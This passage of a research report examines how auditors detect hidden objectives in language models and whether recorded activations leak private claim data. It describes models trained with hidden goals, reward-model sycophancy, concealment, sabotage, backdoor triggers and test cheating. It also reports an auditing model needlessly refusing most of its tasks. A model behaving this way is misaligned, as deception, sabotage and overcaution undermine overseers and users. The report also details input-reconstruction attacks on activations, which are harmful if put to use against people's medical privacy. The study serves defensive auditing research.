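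They began with tasks that other researchers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as naming a country's currency from the activations for the country's name. On Llama, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model, given only the text and no activations, was also right 64% of the time. Next they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and gave its output to an ordinary model. This did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks, so a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

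One experiment separated what the target model knew from what the verbalizer, the model that describes its activations in words, knew. The target was trained on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. It learned these facts, but both verbalizers tested scored zero on all six attributes. A second experiment reversed this, so that the verbalizer knew the facts and the target did not. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero here too, but the verbalizer LIT gave the answers from the biographies 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and so reported facts that the target had never learned.

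The first result may have another explanation, because the researchers took activations only from the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, and the facts may not have been present there. The second is harder to dismiss. For example, if an insurer's verbalizer had learned from other sources that a certain clinic treats depression, it might attribute that knowledge to a model that had no information about the clinic.

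Later experiments answer part of the objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description indicated the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at that token. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

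The edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that another experiment avoids. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers could not reproduce this behaviour through Anthropic's public service. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, which produced more odd numbers than adding a random direction did. The edit contained no numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. These results connect the descriptions to directions that can affect the model's output, but they do not confirm each statement in a description. The added direction may also have activated a route the model was not using, as a patch can.

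Experiments with secret words provide better evidence that some of the information comes from the target model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs trained on ordinary models described the activations of twelve versions that had later learned to conceal a word. The NLAs named the word at 14 to 27% of positions, although they had never been trained on it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the version concealing a word, and recovered the word for most models. The subtraction should remove much of what both models encode about the input, so the word is less likely to have come from recovering the input text. NLAs have also helped automated auditors find a hidden goal planted in a model.

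Someone with permission could give Ms Brandt's redacted file to an ordinary language model and ask whether the claimant has been treated for depression. If its answers match the verbalizer's, the verbalizer has added no evidence about what the insurer's model inferred.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Ms Brandt wants to know which part of her file changed the answer of an insurer's model, which has not learned a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues tested verbalizers on questions about which part of a prompt changed a model's answer. They collected unexpected behaviour from models answering ordinary prompts, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour changed. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in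 1 of 30.

A second model then had to predict whether each edit would make a difference. It always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It could not run the edit. These are the AUCs for 1,294 predictions about Gemma:

| Evidence available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
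| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions stated the cause for only three.

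The NLA's descriptions were sometimes misleading. Gemma once looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had not asked for, because that name was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name came from the tool's default setting.

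Karvonen and colleagues suggest that verbalizers do better at finding secrets because a planted secret appears in the activations as something foreign to the prompt, whereas an ordinary cause is already in the prompt along with everything else. Bazzani and Mossing ran into a similar limit when they used NLA descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their design changes clearly helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. Getting that information might require access to the weights, or better tools might still extract it from the activations.

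In the prediction test, when the NLA changed Claude's prediction about an edit that had altered the behaviour, 82% of the changes were in the wrong direction, towards "no effect". An auditor who finds no mention of depression in the descriptions of Ms Brandt's file could easily make the same mistake and clear the insurer.

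## How audits do when the right answer is known

When a verbalizer doesn't mention depression, the auditor can't tell whether it missed something or there was nothing to find, because nobody can observe the real reason for the model's answer. Researchers get around this by planting flaws. They train a defect or a hidden goal into a model, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors find it. If they include models without planted flaws, they also learn how often auditors report flaws that don't exist.

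### One hidden goal, four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if users would not want it. Developers train models like Haiku partly with reward models, which score answers in place of human raters.

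Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same test, describe the two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide why. The model then also acted on the other five, which it knew only from the documents. This is good evidence that it had learned a general goal rather than just 47 separate habits.

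Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Two could use sparse autoencoders, and quickly found features related to reward-model bias that led them to the answer. A third team had no autoencoder features, but it had the training data and could sample from the model without restrictions. It succeeded by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue, with an opening that looked like a private planning note about what the reply must not mention. The fourth team could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, and it failed.

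These results don't establish that auditors need internal access. The third team succeeded without autoencoders. The fourth team failed, but it lacked the training data and the ability to prefill as well as the internals, so we can't tell which of these it needed. Only one team worked at each of the two lower levels of access, so differences in skill may also explain the results.

After the game, the researchers compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer. Analysing the training data and examining autoencoder features worked best, although keyword searches of the data helped only people who knew what to look for. Having the model write as someone other than the assistant, such as the user, was also promising and required only the model's output. In that role, the model retained the same information but was less likely to withhold it.

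### Agents play the same game

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Auditing agents, which are language models equipped with tools, can start over as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent.

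Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in this earlier work succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. They worry that the successful autoencoder partly served as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Most outside auditors would have an autoencoder trained on generic text, if they had one at all, so they are unlikely to repeat the success of the two teams in 2025.

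In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried again with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They trained the NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on generic text only. The auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to list as many of the model's odd behaviours as it could and find their root cause. The agent could find the root cause using only the NLA and chats with the model. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the reply. In the NLA's descriptions, this appeared as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for what connected them, and it did not reliably help the agent.

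The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. It mostly helped the agent explain behaviours it had already seen. Searching the training data could work just as well. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA gave these agents no further advantage. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and searched there.

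Two features of the experiment made the NLA's task easier than in a real audit. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to examine, and this mattered because descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned the contents of the invented documents and may have identified the chocolate bias from that knowledge. A description produced this way is still useful as a lead.

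### Fifty-six models instead of one

To judge auditing methods on more than one model with one hidden goal, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that shows the model good answers or a stricter one that also penalises confessions. Before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stricter method, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

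The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It always had ordinary chat and usually one more tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
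| Continuing raw text, in bulk | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in bulk | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in bulk | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate automated audit | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. Without this help, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

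The five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, helped mainly with the easiest models, those trained on documents and then by the milder method. On these, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and then by the milder method, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained by the stricter method. Much of the output-only tools' advantage also came from how the researchers had planted the flaws. Having the model continue raw text revealed 86.6% of behaviours in the easiest group, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from such text. On models trained on conversations and then by the stricter method, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

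Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. One model, for example, cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. When the agent had the option of making the model continue raw text, it never used that option in two thirds of attempts.

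Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow this gap. Still, their results are a reason to test a tool together with the person or agent who will use it. An insurer's auditor, for example, may get a list of features that includes the right one and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Internal tools did make a large difference in some cases. With chat alone, the agent exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with two of the output-only tools. No internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The users in those messages claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed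 the agent what to test.

### Clinical models, from the weights and from queries

Two studies from November 2026 planted flaws in much smaller models that make medical decisions or predictions. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) used a task similar to the insurer's. A network received eight facts about a request for a radiotherapy plan and either sent the request to automated planning or escalated it to a physicist. The protocol required escalation if any of four conditions held, such as the requested dose exceeding the permitted maximum.

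Nusrat and Nusrat trained 21 small networks for their main test, 18 of them flawed. For twelve, they arranged the training data so that one condition never held unless another did. The network could then ignore the first condition and still decide every training case correctly. Three networks had a shifted threshold, and three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of values that led to the wrong decision. Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and each network's 433 parameters, but it had no data and could not run code. It correctly described the flaw in 16 of the 18, missing two of the triggers.

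The auditor was less reliable on the five healthy networks, two of which came from a pilot study. It cleared two without being pressed for an answer and a third only tentatively after running out of time. It reported a flaw that did not exist in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. When it tried to repair the supposed flaw, its edit turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones. The audits of healthy networks had more technical interruptions than the others, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, this weakness matters to an insurer that wants an auditor to confirm that its model follows the rules.

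Simpler methods also found most of the flaws. A network that ignores a condition tends to have weak weights on the inputs for that condition. A short calculation based on this identified the ignored condition every time, though the researchers chose it knowing what kind of flaw to expect. With up to 150 test requests of its own design and no access to the weights, Claude found all five of the ignored conditions and shifted thresholds it was given, found one trigger in three and cleared the one healthy network. Comparing each network's decisions with the protocol on about 400,000 requests separated every flawed network from every healthy one, and took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks. The insurer could do the same for its 10,000-euro rule, but a program can't as easily determine whether two documents contradict each other.

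In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested an auditor that could query a model for predictions but not see its weights. They trained eight models on records from a stroke trial to predict death or disability, and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies predicted too little risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at some value. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed copies. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script written for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

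GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, with a higher average for the clean models (17.3 per audit) than for the flawed ones (10.0). Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, and 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits, so a reader who knew there was a serious flaw would have found it easily. But most clean models also got a list of problems, so a reader who didn't know whether a model was flawed could have mistaken the first problem listed for a serious flaw.

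### When internal access pays

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, compares the two kinds of access most directly. They trained networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 with only the predictions, and it raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. When it had to read the weights without a calculator, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights. With no calculator and instructions only to answer the user's request, it declined 17 of 21 auditing and repair tasks as impossible to settle. Adding one paragraph of instructions to make reasonable choices and continue removed these refusals.

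These networks had at most 25 inputs, each with a name and a known range, so an auditor could vary any of them. A claim file has thousands of tokens and no list of named inputs. Internal access is more useful there because it can suggest what to vary, as it did for the model with a bias against AI regulation. It is also more useful when a model conceals its reasons and the training data is unavailable, as in the May 2026 audit. Internal access does not reliably expose hidden triggers. Reading the weights and sending queries each found one trigger in three, and Nusrat and Nusrat cite proofs that someone can hide a trigger from any efficient inspection of the weights.

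How much a model writes also affects how well an audit does. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 clinical models with planted biases. Auditors who used only the output succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. The insurer's model writes a single word, so its auditor has no written reasoning to read. That is a reason to look inside the model, but internal tools may not find what the output leaves out.

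### What a good score is worth

A method that finds planted flaws may still miss flaws that arise by accident. In the pilot study by Nusrat and Nusrat, the researchers planted an ignored condition in four networks, and Claude found it in all four. But Claude did not report that the same networks also wrongly sent about a quarter of requests with a different problem to automated planning, because of an unintended gap in the training data.

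Language models may have the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared ways of planting the same quirk and found that activation oracles detected it much better after some training methods than after others, even when it was equally strong in the model's behaviour. Which methods made a quirk easy to read also varied between quirks, tools and models, so researchers can't correct for this with a fixed downward adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether an advantage measured on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

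In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the test was easy by design, because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Two benign models are also too few to estimate a false alarm rate. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

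The scoring rules also affect the results. For the May 2026 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted an existing automatic grader because it gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with them, and then used the same instructions for all runs. The change was reasonable, but it favoured the kind of evidence that their own tool produces. They also tuned the grader on the reports they used to check agreement, so that agreement doesn't show how well it graded others. In AuditBench, an agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed, whereas an auditor who accused the insurer of ten violations would not get the same credit if only one were real.

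The insurer's auditor could run a planted-flaw test without reading any real claims. The insurer would make copies of its model, train some to penalise invented claimants with a psychiatric history, and train the others on harmless examples. If the auditor's method detected the penalty in nine of ten altered copies but also reported it in three of ten harmless copies, a positive result on the real model would only triple the odds that the penalty exists.

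Even a correct finding about the model's general behaviour would not explain one decision. Suppose the auditor proves that the model sends 30 of every 100 claimants with a psychiatric history to review, and would send 25 of the same 100 if their files did not mention it. If removing the history never moves a claim from PAY to REVIEW, the history changed the outcome of 5 of the 30 claims sent to review. Without further evidence, there is a one in six chance that it changed the outcome of Ms Brandt's claim.

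## What recorded activations reveal about a hidden input

An auditor can run a planted-flaw test on invented claims, but Ms Brandt's complaint requires evidence about her own claim, and the auditor may not open the file. The insurer could instead hand over the attention weights and activations recorded during the run, with the words removed. Nobody can read a letter from these numbers by eye, but the compromise works only if nobody can recover the file's contents from them by other means and the auditor can still use them to judge the decision.

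### A curious auditor

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internal states conceal the input text. One potential attacker in the study is an auditor who has permission to examine these states and follows the rules of the audit, but keeps a copy and later tries to reconstruct the text. The auditor knows which layer the states came from and has the state at every token position. The study covers both an auditor who has the model's weights and one who doesn't but can run other texts through the model and record the resulting states.

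The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their long test texts came from public collections of medical questions, mental-health questions and programming tasks. Using the model's weights, they recovered a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token-matching score (F1) of 86.88 out of 100. On the 25 longest mental-health queries, the average score was 97.88 with the best settings. None of these long reconstructions was perfect. Typical errors were stray characters and near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", but a reader could still follow the story easily.

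Giving the auditor only late layers would help a little to hide the input. On prompts of at most 63 tokens, the best score for recovering the prompt fell from 88 at layer 2 of Llama-2 to 56 at layer 32, the last layer.

Dong and colleagues also tested recovery without the weights, by training a second model to translate states into text. This model scored 81.6 on queries of about 1,000 tokens. On states from the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored about 91 for mental-health queries but only 60 for programming tasks, which were less like the general instructions it was trained on. Its output was fluent but sometimes left out whole sentences. The insurer therefore can't rely on withholding the weights to keep inputs hidden, because an auditor who develops probes may well need to run test texts through the model and record the states, and those records could be used to train such a translator.

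### Why different texts leave different states

Many people expected the text to be unrecoverable because a transformer's layers seem to discard information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under certain assumptions no two prompts produce the same final state. If s and s′ are prompts, θ is the model's parameters and r is the state at the last position, then with probability one:

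s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof takes one pair of prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the parameters:

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

Transformers with suitable components are real-analytic functions of their parameters, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing on it, just as a random point on a page has no chance of landing exactly on a given line. Finding one setting of the parameters that separates two prompts is therefore enough to show that random starting values separate them with certainty. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting, for example by making a head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Training doesn't undo the separation, because a step of gradient descent can't squash a region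 with volume into such a thin set. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result covers all pairs at once.

The proof assumes smooth components, random starting values from a continuous distribution, a finite number of ordinary gradient steps and exact real numbers. Computers break the last assumption because they round. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that the guarantee also doesn't cover common training practices such as clipping gradients or updating parameters at low precision. The proof is therefore a strong reason to expect unique states in the insurer's model, but the remaining evidence has to come from experiments.

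Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. Storing the weights of several models with only 4 bits per number produced no identical states either. When von Strauss rounded the activations themselves to 8 bits, all the sampled prompts still had distinct states, but rounding to 4 bits removed enough information to make a small number of them identical. The hardest pairs also became harder to separate as prompts grew longer.

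*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the full list of the model's output probabilities. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, an earlier method that used only output scores scored 75 on token matching for short prompts. An auditor who receives the scores for all 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary may therefore learn a lot about the file. The gap between the REVIEW and PAY logits reveals far less because it is a single number.

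### From a unique state to a readable file

A unique state identifies the text only for someone who can find the text that matches it. A file of 5,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 could be any of 128,000^5,000 texts, a number with more than 25,000 digits. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering a text from only its last state to future work. Their method requires the states at every position. Each state depends only on the text up to that point, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than exponentially. With these states and the model's weights, they recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small without error.

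In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied the same problem on GPT-2 with prompts of 10 tokens. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a wider and longer search. Most of the errors were in common function words such as "of", while content words were recovered almost perfectly. Such errors would not protect anyone described in a medical letter, because the content words carry the sensitive details.

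They also found that an attacker with the weights can check a reconstruction without having the original, by running the recovered text through the model. Correct text reproduces the recorded states almost exactly, while incorrect text produces states that diverge from the first wrong token onward. An auditor who already knows most of Ms Brandt's letter, perhaps because the clinic uses a standard form, could use the same comparison to try a list of diagnoses and see which one matches. Even a single recorded state might be enough.

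In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an input they could recover from a single last-token state without such guesses. They recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. The word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages, and in a smaller model it was 0.30 for 128 and 256 tokens. They recovered the topic much better than the wording. On short clinical summaries, unlike anything in the training data, the method kept part of the medical context but made up details, including an implausible body mass index. With one state from the end of Ms Brandt's file, the auditor probably could not recover her letter but might well learn that the file concerns mental health, which is the fact the policy protects.

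Insurers also receive photographs and scans. In *Inverting the Hidden*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered text and images from two models that process both, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using states from about two thirds of the way through the models. They correctly identified 98 to 99.9% of text tokens. The reconstructed images kept the layout and colours of the originals, with about half the pixel error of the best earlier method. The attacker had the weights of all the layers that produced the states. The researchers also trained and tested their tools on different examples from the same datasets, which is easier than reconstructing an unfamiliar claim file. They shrank every image to 336 by 336 pixels, too small to read a scanned page, so the image results are more relevant to photographs of damage or injuries than to letters. Their theorem covers the recovery of selected visual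 attributes from small variations of an image, not of every pixel.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that hidden states are "the prompt in disguise" and that storing or transmitting them should carry the same data-protection duties as storing or transmitting the text. This is their view of what the law should require, not a ruling. The experiments support it for full recordings, so the insurer should treat handing over every activation as handing over the file.

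### Trying to blur the recording

The obvious defense is to distort the activations just enough to hide the text. Dong and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on Llama-3-8B, using mental-health queries and the version of their attack that doesn't need the model's weights. They measured the model's quality with MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | Effect on recovery | Cost in quality |
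|---|---|---|
| Storing the model's weights with 8 or 4 bits per number | Almost none | Slight, and only at 4 bits |
| Setting random entries of the states to zero | Reconstructions stayed above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, even with 70% or more of the entries removed | At 70%, close to guessing |
| Adding noise to the input vectors | Almost none at a noise level of 0.01; recovery failed at 0.05 | Below 40% at 0.01, guessing at 0.05 |
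| Adding noise to the states (differential privacy) | None at levels that cost little quality | Some text remained recoverable even when the model was nearly useless |

These losses in quality don't carry over directly to an audit, because Dong and colleagues measured them when the rest of the model had to continue from the damaged states. The insurer could let its model decide from the intact states and damage only the auditor's copy. The decision would then be unaffected, but the auditor's probes and patches might work less well. How much less is an open question, since a probe that reads one strong direction might survive noise that ruins a long calculation. The insurer could not do the same with noise on the input vectors, because that noise changes everything the model computes afterwards, and the auditor would receive a recording of a run that did not produce the decision.

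Trained defences work better than random noise. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports adapters that disguise the states and cut an attack's accuracy by 37 to 43 points, to about 51%, on airline reviews, medical texts and legal texts. Perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, rose less than tenfold. Random noise either left the attack's accuracy at 65 to 89% or raised perplexity far more. Half the tokens of a medical letter can still reveal a diagnosis, although the adapters hid conditions and drug names in some of the medical examples. An older approach is to train the network itself to leave private facts out of its states, but *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) found that this makes the network somewhat less accurate. An insurer could use this approach for future claims, but it wouldn't help with Ms Brandt's, because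 the retrained model would not be the one that decided her claim.

The largest reduction in prompt recovery comes from a system that keeps prompts confidential from the cloud company running the model. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) reports that, with this system, an attacker recovered 1.34% of prompt tokens on average, down from 97.56%. The system is meant to keep the cloud company from learning anything about the prompt, whereas an auditor has to learn something from the recorded activations.

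### Attention maps without the activations

An attention map contains much less information than a full recording because it leaves out the information that the attention heads moved. The insurer would still have to remove the words along the map's edges to hide the file's contents, and the map's size would still reveal the file's length.

The closest evidence on what such maps reveal comes from *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that save computation by attending to only a selected part of the text. A classifier given only a record of which tokens the model had selected identified which of 60 illnesses a query concerned in 83 to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model and its selection method. Guessing would be right in fewer than 2%. The same kind of record revealed people's sex in at least 94% of cases.

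The experiment made classification easier because every prompt contained the same known instructions, the researchers had thousands of labelled queries for training, and they had written the medical queries from templates. Real claim files vary more, so accuracy would probably be lower. But an insurer's model also receives the same instructions with every claim, and a full attention map is more detailed than a list of selected tokens. The result is enough to show that attention maps can't be assumed to be anonymous.

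Naming an illness from a list is still much easier than reconstructing a letter. It is not known whether anyone could recover a whole file from complete attention maps. Attention weights depend on the text, so an auditor with the model could at least check guesses about the text against them, as with activations. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes another leak, in which attention patterns help to reveal whether a text was in a model's training data. If the insurer trained its model on past claims, this could expose people who have nothing to do with the audit.

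### What the auditor loses without the file

Even if a recording of activations revealed nothing about the file's contents, it would be a poor substitute for the file. The recording covers only one run, and the auditor needs the file to make the edited copy for a second run.

An auditor with the weights and all the states of one layer could partly get around this by altering the states, for example by setting their value along the direction for depression to its midpoint, and letting the model recompute the later layers. But Dong and colleagues needed the same access, the weights and the states at every position, to recover a 4,112-token medical query. If the insurer allows this test on a full recording, it can't assume that the auditor is unable to read the file.

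Flags are also harder to use, because someone has to look at the claims to tell the correct flags from the false ones. Someone also has to check a verbalizer's description against the letter, because it may contain invented details.

The most serious loss is the ability to detect misreadings, because activations record the model's interpretation of a file, which can differ from its contents. Suppose an invoice and a treatment plan are both dated 12 March, but the model reads the plan's date as 21 March. A feature for "documents disagree" becomes active and the model answers REVIEW. In the recording, the model appears to have applied the insurer's rule correctly. Anyone with the two documents would see that they agree and that the claim should have been paid. If the model instead overlooks a real contradiction, the feature stays inactive and PAY appears justified, so the recording hides that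 error too.

In principle the true date is still in the activations, because the states identify the text. But to find it, the auditor would have to reconstruct the file, which defeats the purpose of withholding it. The reconstruction might also garble the date. In one reconstruction by Dong and colleagues, "2/2/2017" came back as "två017". Errors like this hardly protect a claimant whose letter is otherwise readable, but they can make it impossible to compare two dates or check an amount against a 10,000-euro limit. Inverting the recording could therefore expose Ms Brandt's diagnosis without showing whether her invoices contradict each other.

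### Two conditions for a release

The difficulty can be put more exactly. Let x be the file, y the decision, and C(x, y) the correct verdict on whether the decision followed the policy. The insurer releases a summary s, which could be anything from the full recording to a single word. A good summary meets two conditions:

1. Sufficiency: C(x, y) = g(s, y), for some rule g that the auditor can actually apply.
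2. Privacy: I(x; s | y, C) ≤ ε, for some small ε.

The first condition means that two files that lead to the same decision and the same summary must also deserve the same verdict. In the second, I is the mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much someone can learn about the file from the summary beyond what they could infer from the decision and the verdict.

Raw activations fail the privacy condition as badly as possible. If each file produces different states s, then s completely determines the file x. For the same reason, the activations contain enough information to determine any verdict that depends on the file, although the auditor may have to recover the text to work it out.

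A bare attention map usually fails on sufficiency. Suppose two claims are identical except that one is for 9,900 euros and the other for 10,100. Their documents are consistent, and the model answers REVIEW to both. The policy required review of the second claim only, but the two maps could look nearly the same. They would probably have small numerical differences, so a reader with unlimited ability might be able to tell which map belongs to which claim. No known rule g can do this, which is why the first condition requires a rule that the auditor can apply.

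The privacy condition is strict because it has no such allowance for limited ability. A single last-token state fails it completely if the state is unique, even though Zhao and colleagues recovered only about half of 16 tokens from one. This strictness is sensible for medical records because an auditor's copy may exist for years and recovery methods are improving.

### Releasing less than the recording

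Instead of releasing a full recording or nothing, the insurer could release a few selected features. To let the auditor check the rule about review, it might provide the strengths of two features for each claim, "amount above the limit" and "documents disagree". If both are near zero and the answer was REVIEW, something else probably drove the decision. The two numbers reveal little more than a justified REVIEW would. But they are subject to the problems of feature labels, and they can't expose a misread date. They also give no direct evidence of whether the model used a claimant's mental-health history. The natural feature for checking that is "mental illness", but its strength in Ms Brandt's file may be enough to reveal her diagnosis.

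A probe score has the same drawback, because a score of 0.77 for psychiatric history is health information about a named person, even if the probe is sometimes wrong. An auditor checking whether the insurer's redaction works doesn't need individual scores. The insurer, or preferably someone independent of it, can report the probe's sensitivity and specificity over 2,000 labelled files.

The number of questions an auditor asks matters as well as their content. Each exact score from a linear probe gives the auditor one equation in the activation's numbers. If the residual stream is 10,000 numbers wide, 10,000 independent probes at one position determine the whole activation there. An auditor who can submit unlimited probes can rebuild the recording position by position. To limit this, the insurer and the auditor should agree on a short list of questions in advance and round the answers.

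The most useful number for Ms Brandt's complaint is the change in the gap between REVIEW and PAY when somebody with permission to read her file removes the remark and runs the model again. The recording doesn't provide this number. Even this number reveals that her file contained something to remove, because the gap would not have changed otherwise.

The smallest useful release is the verdict alone, a yes or no that contains at most one bit. A correct verdict satisfies both conditions by definition, but it can still reveal private information. If the verdict is that the model used a claimant's mental-health history, the auditor learns that the claimant has such a history. The privacy condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to what the summary adds to the verdict. Ms Brandt made the complaint and can agree to the disclosure. For everyone else, the insurer could publish totals,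 such as the number of violations among 2,500 claims, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

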